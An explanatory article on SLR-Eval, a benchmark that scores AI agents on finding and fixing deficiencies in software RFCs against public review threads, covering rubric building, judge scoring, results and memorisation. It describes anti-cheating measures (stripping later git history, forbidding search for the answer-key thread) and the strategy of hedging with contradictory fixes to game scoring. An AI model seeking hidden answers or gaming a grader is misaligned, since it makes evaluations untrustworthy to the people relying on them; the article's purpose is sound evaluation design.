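Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) each read the initial proposal and the review thread, then draft a list of criteria. Each criterion must come from the discussion, make sense by itself, and cover a single deficiency or decision that an agent could find independently of the others. It must also state which near misses earn no credit.

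SpecBench covered the timeout in the Kubernetes gang scheduling proposal in one item. Under the rule about single points, SLR-Eval splits it into three criteria. One covers the timeout's unclear start and end, another covers the objection to letting users set it, and a third covers the reviewers' solution, which was to remove it from the alpha API.

A revision criterion exists only if the thread settled the matter. The gang scheduling rubric, for example, lists the missing comparison with existing tools as a deficiency but has no matching revision criterion. This is fair to the agent, which can't lose revision credit on a question the thread left open. But it also limits the revision half of the test to problems that reviewers solved in public, which may be the easier ones.

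GPT-5.6 Sol merges the three drafts and scores each merged criterion from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions of quality. Four dimensions measure how faithful the criterion is to the thread:

- whether the proposal and discussion really establish the point
- whether the criterion tests a deficiency or a revision, as its label says
- whether it reflects how far the reviewers resolved the matter
- whether it preserves the scope of their objection and their reasons.

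Another dimension is whether the point matters to the system's behaviour, compatibility, safety or integration, or to the proposal's acceptance. The remaining five are about form, namely whether the criterion covers one point, is specific, states what the judge should look for, allows a reliable yes or no, and doesn't depend on any other criterion. The model recommends changes based on these scores, then goes through the list again and makes only those that the proposal and thread support.

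This produced 1,709 draft criteria. Two graduate-level researchers read each one alongside the relevant discussion and independently decided whether to keep, revise, split, merge or drop it. They had no written guidelines beyond the rules for drafting. They both left 1,314 criteria (76.9%) unchanged and settled their disagreements by discussion. The final count of changed or dropped criteria was 412, which must include at least 17 that both had first left unchanged. The total still rose to 1,726 because splitting a criterion creates new ones.

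After the review, GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the 904 deficiency criteria into four classes: omission, ambiguity, inconsistency and ineffectiveness. Omissions, where the proposal doesn't cover a necessary case, behaviour, interface, constraint or justification, make up 58.0%. The most common subject, at 21.9%, is interfaces and the format of the data that programs exchange.

### Grouping and weighting

GPT-5.6 Sol then arranges each rubric as a tree with at most four levels. The criteria are the leaves, and the nodes above them only group related criteria. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of tree to grade agents' attempts to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers.

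Grouping the criteria in a tree keeps one topic from dominating the score merely because it produced many criteria. Ten small points about one setting share their group's weight, whereas in a flat list with equal weights they would together count ten times as much as a single objection to the whole design.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each give every node a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent. The number of criteria under a node is not supposed to affect its weight. Each node gets the weight chosen by a majority of the models, and the researchers inspect the result.

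The trees have 2,481 weighted nodes. All three models assigned the same weight to 48.4% of them, and two of the three agreed on another 50.3%. All three differed on the remaining 32 nodes, so the researchers decided those weights. Random weights would have all matched on only about 11% of nodes and all differed on about 22%, so the models' ratings of importance were clearly similar.

Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand, and one of each paper's authors helped write its rubric, which took several weeks per paper. SLR-Eval's procedure doesn't include asking the original reviewers which of their objections mattered most. That would be hard to do for a thread from 2014 with dozens of participants, but their opinion would be better evidence than agreement among three models.

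GPT-5.6 Sol is used in nearly every stage that involves models, and it is also one of the 23 agents tested. An agent is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. No agent's predictions are used to build the rubrics, so a model can't tailor a rubric to answers it has already given.

### Removing the future

The agent works with the project as it stood at the task cutoff, the date of the initial proposal. Git stores old and new versions together, so an agent given an old version could retrieve later ones with a simple command. The researchers' setup program therefore chooses a commit from before the cutoff and deletes everything that isn't part of that commit's history. It also deletes other branches, version tags, links to online copies, and the logs that Git keeps for recovering lost work. Then it checks the date of every remaining commit. Each run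 starts from a fresh copy, and the program repeats the checks before the agent begins.

For every project except Linux, the agent also gets saved discussions of earlier RFCs. It has no internet access, so it searches them by number or keyword with a small offline program. For Kubernetes, React and Rust, they include issues and pull requests from the RFC repository. Discussions from Kubernetes' main code repository aren't available, so the agent can see, for example, how part of the scheduler changed but can't read what reviewers wrote about the change at the time.

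The program removes the thread for the proposal under review and every other thread that anyone started or updated after the cutoff. If someone commented in 2024 on a discussion from 2018, this cautious rule removes the whole discussion from a task dated 2020, even though reviewers in 2020 could have read nearly all of it. Older tasks probably lose more this way because there has been more time for late comments.

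The agent's instructions also forbid it to look for the later review thread or any commit made after the cutoff, even if it finds a way to. They mention that the thread contains the benchmark's answer key, so they explicitly tell the agent that this is a test.

### What the agent has to write

The agent writes one file with a row for each problem. Each row lists the affected part of the design, the deficiency, a proposed revision and supporting evidence from the code, the proposal or earlier discussions. The revision must be a concrete change to the design document and include a reason. A request for more discussion or better documentation doesn't qualify.

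The agent may submit any number of rows. Hamblin and colleagues ask it for every distinct, substantial problem it can support, with the most serious first. The ranking would help a maintainer with little time, but it doesn't affect the score. The evidence doesn't affect the score by itself either, because the judges may not use it to fill in anything missing from the deficiency or revision.

The agent must give the *most likely* revision, use the project's history to infer what reviewers probably decided, and prefer the smallest change that the evidence supports. So an agent that expects the reviewers to accept a mediocre compromise should write down that compromise, whereas a human reviewer would normally argue for the design they thought best, and might persuade the others. The researchers need an instruction like this because they can't check a design against a thread that never considered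 it. But it means the revision score partly measures how well the agent predicts what a group of people will decide.

### Nine verdicts on each criterion

Three judge models each mark the agent's file three times. A judge sees the rubric and the predictions but neither the proposal nor the thread, and it can't look anything up. For each criterion it returns one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Value |
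|---|---|
| A prediction, or several together, satisfies the criterion | +1 |
| A prediction covers only part of it | 0 |
| A prediction is related but doesn't satisfy it | 0 |
| No prediction is relevant | 0 |
| A prediction contradicts it | −1 |

The judge also lists up to three predictions that support its verdict and explains the decision in at most 40 words.

The judge grades the agent's description of a deficiency separately from its proposed revision, so doing well on one can't make up for a missing or vague answer on the other. One prediction can satisfy several criteria. The judge reads the agent's full text, whereas SpecBench's judges compared shortened, three-part versions of each objection.

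The score for a criterion is the median of the nine values. An agent therefore gets +1 if at least five verdicts are "satisfied" and −1 if at least five are "contradicted". Any other result scores 0, including a split of four satisfied, four contradicted and one partial.

Grading 23 agents on 1,726 criteria requires 39,698 decisions, or about 357,000 individual verdicts. Human experts could check a sample of the verdicts but could hardly produce them all.

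### Why a contradiction now costs credit

Without SpecBench's limit on predictions, an agent could propose several incompatible fixes in case one was right. For example, the gang scheduling draft left open how a pod would join a group, so an agent could recommend labels in one row and a field on the pod in the next.

Deducting credit makes that strategy risky. The reviewers chose the field, so recommending labels conflicts with their decision. As in bpref, known bad answers now lower the score, but a prediction that matches nothing in the rubric still does not.

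Suppose an agent thinks a revision has a 40% chance of matching the reviewers' decision and a 20% chance of contradicting it. Including the revision gains, on average, 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 of the criterion's value. If the chances were reversed, the agent should leave it out. Many wrong revisions will neither match nor contradict anything, so the penalty should mainly discourage guesses about questions where reviewers chose between clear alternatives.

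The penalty discourages hedging less than it could, because the judges have no instruction for a file that contains both the right answer and its opposite. Each judge has to choose one verdict, and they may disagree. The penalty also doesn't discourage long lists of trivial complaints, which would annoy a real maintainer. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't need a long list for gang scheduling. At its maximum reasoning setting, it submitted 32 pairs, fewer than the 45 that SpecBench's rule would have allowed for 36 deficiencies.

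### Calculating one score

The score of a group in the tree is the weighted mean of the scores directly below it:

group score = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

The calculation starts with the criteria and continues up the tree to the root. The root's score, which can range from −1 to 1, is the task score. An agent's benchmark score is the plain average of its 58 task scores.

The gang scheduling rubric has 70 criteria, and Opus 5.5 scored 0.525. One small group of four criteria deals with the timeout. Their weights are 2, 2, 2 and 3, and Opus satisfied the first and last:

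(2×1 + 2×0 + 2×0 + 3×1) / (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 5/9 = 0.556

Opus noticed that the draft didn't define when the timer started or what happened afterwards. It recommended removing the setting from the alpha API and using a fixed timeout in the scheduler, which matches the reviewers' decision. The released alpha also worked this way, with a fixed timeout of five minutes, according to Kubernetes' v1.35 documentation.

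But Opus wanted to remove the setting because the draft explained it poorly. It missed the reviewers' most important objection, that one user could hold resources that others needed, and none of the nine verdicts gave it credit for raising that. The agent has to give a reason for each change, but Opus still got full credit for the revision without giving this one.

The timeout group belongs to a branch about the life cycle of a group of pods and its integration with the scheduler. This branch has four parts, with weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. The timeout is the third:

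(2×1.000 + 3×0.778 + 2×0.556 + 3×0.778) / 10 = 0.778

The whole rubric has four main branches, and this one is again the third:

(3×0.380 + 3×0.561 + 2×0.778 + 2×0.436) / 10 = 0.525

The timeout group has 20% of the weight in its branch, and the branch has 20% of the weight in the task, so the four timeout criteria together are worth 4% of the score. The missed objection about holding resources is worth 2/9 of that, or about 0.9% of the score. A single criterion rarely changes the result much in a rubric this large.

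Hamblin and colleagues also calculate separate scores for finding problems (identification) and fixing them (revision). For each score, they keep only the criteria of that type, with the same relative importance as in the full tree, and rescale them so that a perfect score is still 1. On this task, Opus scored 0.616 for identification and 0.449 for revision.

### The effect of one contradiction

On a question about updates, Opus recommended making an application's list of groups and their policies immutable in alpha, but the reviewers had decided that a group's size could change. All nine verdicts were "contradicted", so the criterion scored −1.

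This criterion has a weight of 3 in a group with a total weight of 14. Opus earned 8 points from the other criteria in the group. If Opus had not addressed the question, the group would have scored 8/14, or 0.571, and the task 0.531. The contradiction reduced the group score to (8 − 3)/14, or 0.357, and the task score to 0.525.

The drop of about 0.006 is also the criterion's share of the whole task. An average criterion in this rubric is worth 1/70, or about 0.014, so this one counts for less than half the average despite having the highest possible weight among its siblings. A weight sets a criterion's importance only relative to its siblings, and the criterion's effect on the final score also depends on the groups above it.

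Opus lost credit for recommending that the minimum number of pods in a group be immutable in alpha, which looks odd in hindsight because the alpha worked that way. Kubernetes (2026) reported that the number was strictly immutable until v1.37, the beta release. The judges applied the rubric correctly, since it records what reviewers settled in the thread, but the developers did not initially build that part as agreed.

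Another of Opus's predictions nearly lost points. Opus correctly pointed out that a group might evict other pods and then fail to start, but it recommended leaving the solution to a later proposal. The reviewers had required a solution for beta. Three of the nine verdicts were "contradicted", too few for a penalty, so the revision scored 0. The current Kubernetes proposal now lists premature evictions among the problems for follow-up proposals, which is close to what Opus recommended.

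### A problem found and its solution missed

Opus had more trouble with the central flaw in the gang scheduling draft, which is that the design places pods one at a time. It described how two groups could keep colliding and how the method could miss a workable arrangement. Opus received credit for identifying the design's limits in eight of the nine verdicts.

For the revision, Opus suggested that the authors state only what the alpha could guarantee, document the remaining risks, and plan a later scheduling cycle that would handle all of a group's pods together. To meet the criterion, Opus had to propose the specific design that the reviewers required for beta, which places the whole group against one snapshot of the cluster. Only one verdict in nine was favorable, so Opus's version scored 0.

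Opus had the main idea, that the scheduler should eventually consider the whole group. But it didn't commit to a release, and the condensed version of its answer that Hamblin and colleagues published doesn't mention a snapshot. The developers added a cycle with a single snapshot in v1.36, one version before beta (Kubernetes, 2026). A programmer who followed Opus's advice could have shipped beta with the deadlock still there. The score of zero seems strict but defensible, given that SLR-Eval has no partial credit.

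On the definition of a group, Opus never asked whether one group could run while another group of the same application couldn't. But its proposal for how pods should join groups included a rule that copies of a group would form independent gangs. Opus needed five verdicts that this rule matched the reviewers' decision that groups are independent. It got three, so it received no credit for the decision either.

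## What agents found and what they missed

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.525 on gang scheduling, compared with an average of 0.39 across the eight Kubernetes tasks and 0.447 across all 58 tasks. Its overall score was the highest that Hamblin and colleagues recorded for any of their 23 agents. The agents were 13 models, some tested at several reasoning settings, which control how long a model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Fable 5.1 came second overall, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best among the models from other companies.

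The table shows eight of the models, each at its best setting. "Finding" is the identification score, "fixing" is the revision score, and the cost is per task at the developer's standard prices in October 2026.

| Model and setting | Score | Finding | Fixing | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 0.447 | 0.489 | 0.393 | $4.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | 0.420 | 0.468 | 0.370 | $3.47 |
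| GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) | 0.304 | 0.353 | 0.245 | $2.55 |
| Grok 4.6 (medium) | 0.254 | 0.342 | 0.166 | $1.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.206 | 0.295 | 0.121 | $0.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (medium) | 0.139 | 0.199 | 0.072 | $0.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (medium) | 0.106 | 0.193 | 0.021 | $0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (medium) | 0.077 | 0.146 | 0.008 | $0.45 |

The top score isn't comparable to GPT-5.4's 44.4% in SpecBench, though the numbers are close, because the tasks and scoring rules are different. GPT-5.4 also isn't among the 23 agents, so the two versions together don't show whether agents improved between May and December.

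Small differences in the table may not mean much. The researchers ran each agent once per task, for a total of 1,334 runs, so they couldn't measure how much an agent's score varies when it repeats a task. They also ran DeepSeek's model in Codex, a program that OpenAI built for its own models, while the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models ran in their own developers' programs. Nobody seems to have published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which are newer than the models tested.

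At least one agent satisfied 64.4% of the 1,726 criteria, well above what Opus 5.5 managed alone. No agent satisfied the remaining 35.6%, or about 614 criteria. The agents missed somewhat different things, so a project that asked several of them to review a draft would probably find more of the draft's problems. It would also get every agent's mistakes. Some of the extra matches must come simply from having 23 attempts.

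Hamblin and colleagues describe these results as a large gap between agents and human experts. But they compared each agent with a group of reviewers and didn't test any maintainer alone, so nobody knows whether one good reviewer would score above 0.447.

### Results by project

Averaged over all the agents, scores were lowest on vLLM (0.13) and TVM (0.15) and highest on Linux and React (both 0.31). The range for a single agent can be much wider. Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting scored 0.70 on Linux and 0.21 on vLLM:

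| | Opus 5.5 (max) | Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | GPT-6 Astra (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Python | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| React | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Rust | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Kubernetes | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| TVM | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| vLLM | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Longer reasoning helped Opus most on Linux, where its score doubled from 0.35 at the medium setting. This would make sense if the Linux prompts contain patches, because an agent that reasons longer can trace more of the code. But GPT-6 Astra gained little on Linux from its higher settings and did slightly better on Python and React, so the project alone doesn't determine how hard a task is.

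On the vLLM tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about three cents per task, surprisingly scored 0.15, higher than Opus 5.5 (0.10) and Fable 5.1 (0.12) at their high settings. Fable scored 0.31 at the next setting up. The vLLM rubrics have about 17 criteria per task, compared with 30 across the whole benchmark, so a few verdicts can change a task's score a lot. There are also only eight vLLM tasks, so these results are weak evidence that Luna understands vLLM better than the more expensive models.

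The low average on vLLM is harder to attribute to chance because it covers all 23 agents. The review records may partly explain it. Much of the careful questioning may have happened in code review or on Slack, as it did for prefix caching. If so, the criteria taken from the issue may be an arbitrary selection of the design's problems, and an agent would have trouble guessing which ones people happened to raise in the issue.

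### The kinds of problem that agents missed

SLR-Eval sorts deficiencies into four classes. An omission leaves out something necessary, and an ambiguity allows materially different readings. An inconsistency is a conflict within the proposal or with the existing system. An ineffective design would miss its goal even if programmers built it exactly as written.

Agents did worst on omissions, satisfying 22.8% of the criteria for them on average. Omissions make up 58% of all deficiencies, so they account for much of what agents missed. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that agents are better at checking what a proposal states than at noticing what it leaves out.

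That is plausible, but omissions are also harder to match to reviewers' comments. A draft has a limited number of sentences that could be unclear or contradictory, while there is no limit to what it could leave out. An agent could report five real gaps and still miss the one a reviewer raised. The low figure therefore combines failing to see gaps with seeing different ones, and the published scores don't separate the two.

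The researchers also had GPT-6.1 Sol sort the deficiencies into 12 areas of concern. Agents did best on fairly local engineering questions, such as whether a change would break existing programs and what data two components exchange. Opus 5.5 satisfied 65.0% of the criteria on backward compatibility and later evolution. An agent can often answer such questions by finding every place in the code that uses an interface and working out how the change would affect each one.

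Agents did worst on scope, rationale and decisions, where they averaged 11.1%. This area is the third most common, with 14.0% of the deficiencies, or about 127 criteria. It covers objections to what a proposal sets out to do and why. The demand for a comparison between gang scheduling in Kubernetes and tools such as Volcano seems typical. An agent couldn't learn from the scheduler's code that the maintainers wanted this comparison before they would take on another feature.

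Objections of this kind also depend more on who is in the thread. Two experienced engineers who study the same code should agree on whether a change breaks an old program, but they may reasonably disagree on whether the change is worth making. An agent that asked for a different justification from the one the reviewers wanted would get no credit. So the 11.1% is good evidence that agents rarely anticipate these objections, but weaker evidence that they can't reason about a design's purpose.

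### Finding a problem and fixing it

Every agent scored lower for fixing problems than for finding them. The gap was fairly small for Opus 5.5, which scored 0.489 for finding problems and 0.393 for fixing them, but much larger for the weaker agents. GPT-5.6 Luna (0.193) and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its medium setting (0.199) were nearly equal at finding problems, but Gemini scored more than three times as high for fixing them. DeepSeek's model found some problems but scored almost nothing for its fixes.

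Part of the difference could arise because an agent that misses a problem is unlikely to fix it. To allow for this, the researchers took the 587 deficiencies that have matching revision criteria and counted how often agents that had found the problem also gave the reviewers' solution. In these cases, agents overall satisfied 47% of the revision criteria, and Opus 5.5 satisfied 60%.

Some of the fixes in the other 53% are incomplete, like Opus's answer to the deadlocks in gang scheduling, but others may be sound designs that the reviewers didn't choose. An engineer who uses an agent to review a draft may not mind, since a well-explained problem is useful even when the draft's author has to work out the solution. The figure matters more for anyone who hopes to let an agent revise the specification and go straight on to building it.

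More reasoning didn't reliably improve the fixes. When GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting was raised from extra-high to maximum, its finding score stayed at 0.353, but its fixing score fell from 0.245 to 0.224. Gemini 3.8 Flash found slightly more problems at its high setting than at medium, but its fixing score fell from 0.072 to 0.035. Grok 4.6 got worse at both finding and fixing problems with more reasoning, while the two newer Claude models improved at both with every increase.

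Contradictions explain much of this decline. Without the penalty for them, the scores of Astra and Gemini would have stayed about level as the setting rose, and Grok's would have fallen half as far. With more reasoning, these agents apparently committed to more decisions that the reviewers had gone against. Each additional revision is another chance to contradict the reviewers, and agents that submitted more predictions didn't necessarily score higher. At its high setting, Grok contradicted the reviewers 2.1 times per task, the most of any agent, and the penalty reduced its score from 0.304 to 0.223. Opus 5.5 contradicted them 1.2 times per task at its maximum setting.

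List length mattered little between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at extra high. Fable submitted 21.1 predictions per task and Astra 22.2, but Fable satisfied 0.59 criteria per prediction and Astra only 0.40. That is about 12 criteria per task for Fable and 9 for Astra, though the two lists take nearly the same amount of reading.

### Cost and effort

Agents that cost more tended to score higher. The rank correlation between cost and score was 0.80, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Score's correlation was only 0.05 with both the number of tokens and the number of tool calls (searches, file reads and commands).

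The two results are consistent because developers charge more per token for their stronger models, so cost largely reflects model quality. Letting a weak model read and write more doesn't make up for its lower quality. DeepSeek's model used 1.8 million tokens per task, about five times as many as Fable 5.1 at its high setting, but scored 0.077, compared with Fable's 0.329.

A single model can still score higher by doing more work. Opus 5.5 used about 50 times as many tokens at its maximum setting as at medium, which raised its score from 0.235 to 0.447 and its cost from $0.32 to $4.89 per task. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, more tokens and tool calls were associated with lower scores.

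Eight agents scored higher than every cheaper agent. Four of them were Opus 5.5 at its four settings, and the cheapest was GPT-6 Luna, at less than a cent per task. Hamblin and colleagues point out that Opus at its high setting gets 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost. That is useful for a company that runs thousands of reviews. But a project like Kubernetes considers far fewer proposals, and each takes up hours of its maintainers' time, so saving four dollars per proposal is hardly worth a weaker review.

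### Would reading more history help?

Agents inspected code much more often than they consulted earlier RFCs and design discussions. GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the tool calls by purpose in 522 runs, which covered nine agents on every task. Inspecting code made up 36% to 65% of an agent's calls, while consulting earlier RFCs and discussions made up only 6% to 16%.

Hamblin and colleagues suggest that future agents could do better by spending more time on design history, because a project's conventions, reasoning and rejected alternatives are often recorded there and not in the code. This would address the area where agents did worst. History helped in one case in SpecBench, where GPT-5.4 found the problem with autoscalers by reading an older review.

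The researchers didn't test this hypothesis. They could have removed the saved discussions from some runs, or told an agent to read more of them, and compared the scores. The share of tool calls is also a crude measure of attention. Opening one long review thread takes a single call but may give an agent more information than it would get from 20 searches for a function name.

The results by project don't clearly support the idea either. The Linux workspaces contain no saved review discussions, yet Linux tied for the highest average. This shows that agents can score well without such discussions, but it doesn't refute the idea, because Linux tasks differ from the others in many other ways. The agents may also have known where the useful evidence was. Most of the criteria they satisfied concern interfaces, compatibility and similar matters, for which the code is the obvious place to look.

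### What practitioners report

Hamblin and colleagues think their results on high-level decisions support what engineers say about working with agents. One of their sources is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, for which Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents who used Claude for design and planning reported smaller productivity gains there than for any other kind of task. Interviewees said they made decisions themselves when these required "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. One engineer delegated everything from new features to debugging but usually kept "the high-level thinking and design".

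The staff answered in August 2025, when Anthropic's best models were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and they were judging their own employer's product. Many also said the boundary was moving. Design and planning had grown from 1% to 10% of the company's use of Claude Code in six months. In a later study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. That split may reflect habit or a wish to stay in charge as much as any weakness in the agent.

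*Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Stephen Toub of Microsoft, reports that maintainers had GitHub's agent open 878 pull requests in the main repository of the .NET programming platform between May 2025 and March 2026. They merged 67.9% of those on which they reached a decision. The rate was 84.7% for removing and cleaning up old code but 54.5% for performance work, where someone has to judge whether a change is worth its drawbacks. These rates partly reflect which tasks the maintainers chose to delegate.

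One Saturday in October 2025, Toub assigned the agent more than 20 issues. Afterward, he thought it was excellent at well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems and "relatively poor at architecting solutions", and he still thought so five months later.

One of that day's issues was a request for .NET's pattern-matching library to reject some odd patterns that it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly and rewrote the tests that now failed. When Toub read the rewritten tests, he realised that the old behaviour had been deliberate, and he closed the request. The agent had edited the files containing evidence that the specification was wrong, but had not drawn that conclusion. In a later case, though, the agent correctly warned in its description of an experimental change that nobody should merge it.

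Toub also complained that the agent didn't look beyond its assignment. It correctly fixed a bug in decoding a text format called Base64, but the developer who had reported the bug then found several variations that the agent hadn't considered. Omissions in SLR-Eval pose a similar problem, since an agent there also has to think of cases that nobody has written down.

These reports agree with the benchmark, but they don't measure quite the same thing. Toub and Anthropic's staff were mostly describing agents that produce designs and code, using models about a year older than the best ones in SLR-Eval. There is also some evidence that newer models can design well when free to choose their own solution. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to rethink and rewrite the live collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 and Claude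 Opus 4.8 scored 63. Two senior engineers who had done the same job scored 89 and 96.

Every's test was a single task, and Fable 5 ran at its maximum setting. SLR-Eval tested it only at medium, where it scored 0.238. The setting may explain some of the contrast, but the tasks also differ. An agent could succeed in Every's test with any architecture that worked, while SLR-Eval required it to find the faults that a particular group of people saw in someone else's plan and then propose what they would agree to do about them.

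## Whether a review thread is a fair answer key

SLR-Eval grades an agent on how closely it agrees with people who discussed the same draft in public, often years ago. The agent's score may be too high if the model read that discussion during training, and too low if the reviewers missed problems or could reasonably have decided otherwise. Both probably happen, and the published results don't show how large either effect is.

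### What the models may remember

The newest proposals in SLR-Eval date from September 2025. GPT-6 Astra, one of the tested models, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Fable 5, another tested model, has training data up to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*. Both models could therefore have learned from every thread in the benchmark during training, even though they were tested in an offline workspace. Hamblin and colleagues report no test of what the models remember.

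A model can also benefit without having memorized the thread. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task from Django, a web framework, whose hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description didn't explicitly specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An agent reviewing an old React or Python proposal may likewise have learned about the finished feature from release notes and tutorials. It could compare that feature with the draft and present the differences as revisions.

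Opus 5.5 may have answered the gang scheduling question from memory. It recommended a fixed timeout and an unchangeable group size, which both matched the released alpha, even where the alpha differed from what the reviewers had agreed. Opus could have remembered these choices if its training data included the alpha's documentation. But a cautious engineer might recommend the same things, because relaxing a rule later is easier than tightening it.

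The scores by project don't settle the question either. Agents did well on React, whose proposals date from 2017 to 2022, as one might expect if they remembered old, famous features. But they scored only about half as high on TVM, whose proposals date from 2021 to 2023 and have also been public for years.

Memorisation and ordinary difficulty would produce much the same scores. People have written far more about React than about TVM, so a model's training data would probably cover React's design decisions many more times. The weaker agents' scores fit this explanation. DeepSeek's model scored 0.18 on React and 0.15 on Python, but no more than 0.07 on any other project. Difficulty could also explain the gap, because general programming knowledge helps a lot with a proposal for a new Python string method, while a change to TVM's memory planning requires knowledge of that particular compiler.

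A task's age is a poor measure of exposure. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found no detectable correlation between a task's year and how often the top ten agents solved it (−0.069, 95% interval −0.148 to 0.012), but more direct tests show that models remember many of those tasks.

### Direct tests of memory on SWE-bench

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's identifier and small parts of its description, but no code. Human experts revealed more of the description in each round and checked the model's answers for details the prompt hadn't supplied, such as the affected file or the logic of the fix. They found clear evidence of leaked information on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. On more than 18%, the model could recall specific parts of the fix or the tests.

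The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the task descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering definitions and rewriting some code without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. Renaming had the largest effect, and rewording the descriptions had almost none.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the disguise simply made tasks harder by trying it on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports memory as the explanation, but with so few tasks solved, the check could easily have missed a modest effect.

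*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for files outside the benchmark. Such a test needs a comparison group because models can get many answers right by guessing well.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) tested agents on refactoring tasks, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, and found that their successful solutions had low similarity to the original patches. The agents were apparently not copying the patches word for word, but they could still have remembered which files to change or what the finished design looked like.

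Researchers could run a test like Chen's on SLR-Eval by giving a model the title and opening paragraph of a proposal, with no workspace, and asking what the reviewers objected to. They would need to compare the results with those for proposals newer than the model's training data, because an experienced engineer can often guess the objections to a design without having read the thread. Repeated runs would provide another clue. *Cross-Context Verification* proposes that a model that has memorised a solution will repeat it in every fresh session, while a model that reasons will vary its answers. However, a model that reasons would also repeat an obvious fix. Hamblin and colleagues ran each agent only once per task, so their results can't be checked this way.

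Disguising the projects would be much harder than for SWE-bench. A researcher could rename React's functions, but many objections concern existing libraries and React users' habits. An agent can't reason about those without knowing that the project is React.

Even the best agent scored only 0.447, so the models haven't memorized enough to reproduce the threads. Memorization may still explain some of that score, and some of the differences between agents whose training data ends at different times. It can also lower an agent's score when the project later abandoned the design in the answer key, as React did with useMutableSource.

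### Using newer threads

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, describes two remedies for exposure: using only tasks created after a model's training cutoff, or writing new tasks and keeping the solutions out of public view. It takes the second approach and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. That approach doesn't work for RFC threads, because their value comes from a real public review.

A test-builder could instead use newer threads, which for GPT-6 Astra means proposals first published after April 2026. The async closures review took less than six weeks, so some of those reviews should already have finished. But every new model moves the date forward, and few proposals in any one project attract enough discussion. Checking the answer keys by hand also takes time, and developers may release another model before the checking is done.

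Lower scores on the new threads wouldn't prove that memory had inflated scores on the old ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that changing the period also changes the tasks, and the new ones may be harder. *InteractBench* (2026) looked for a sudden drop in scores as the test moved to later programming problems, and found only gradual changes for six models. SLR-Eval has only eight or ten tasks per project, too few for this method to work well.

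Comparing two models with different training cutoffs would be more informative. If the newer model leads slightly on threads that neither could have read, but by much more on threads that only it could have read, memory would be a likely reason for the extra lead, because both models faced the same tasks.

### Proposals and comments written by AI

Unlike a thread from 2018, one from 2026 may contain text written by a language model. If a reviewer pastes in a model's criticisms, the answer key partly consists of that model's output, and an agent built on a similar model has an advantage. AI-written proposals could also lower an agent's score if its model misses the same gaps when reviewing as when writing, or raise it if the model detects its own usual mistakes.

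There don't seem to be any figures on how much AI-written text RFC threads contain, but Rust's developers are worried about AI contributions in general. In April, traviscross (2026) reported an increase in unwanted and unhelpful contributions made with AI and proposed a project-wide policy in *Add contribution policy for AI-generated work*, a pull request that has since closed. In May, clarfonthey (2026) opened another proposal, *Project-wide LLM policy*.

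In August, the Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) announced narrower rules that five Rust teams had agreed on for the repository containing the compiler and standard library. People may not have a language model write their comments, issues or pull request descriptions there, according to It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo*. Linuxiac's *Rust Adopts Official Policy for AI-Generated Contributions* explains that authors must disclose AI-generated code and that accepted changes can carry an "ai-assisted" label.

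A label like that would help a test-builder decide which threads to leave out. However, the policy proposed in *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026) excludes the project's other repositories, including the one that holds Rust's RFCs. Even with a ban there, a reviewer could probably ask a model for objections and put the best ones in their own words without being caught.

If a model suggested an objection and the maintainers accepted it, the objection is still real and the thread still has some value as an answer key. Such objections mainly distort comparisons between agents, because the answer key then favours whichever models the reviewers used. Threads from before about 2022 largely avoid this problem, but they have been public longest, so models are more likely to have trained on them.

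### No score for one expert

Hamblin and colleagues compared agents with whole groups of people who argued for weeks or months, so the agents' scores don't show how an agent compares with one expert reviewer. Every agent missed about a third of the criteria, but one person would miss many of them too.

A researcher couldn't get this missing figure from the threads, even by scoring each reviewer against a key built from everyone else's comments. A good reviewer who commented late might score close to zero because the others had already raised the obvious problems.

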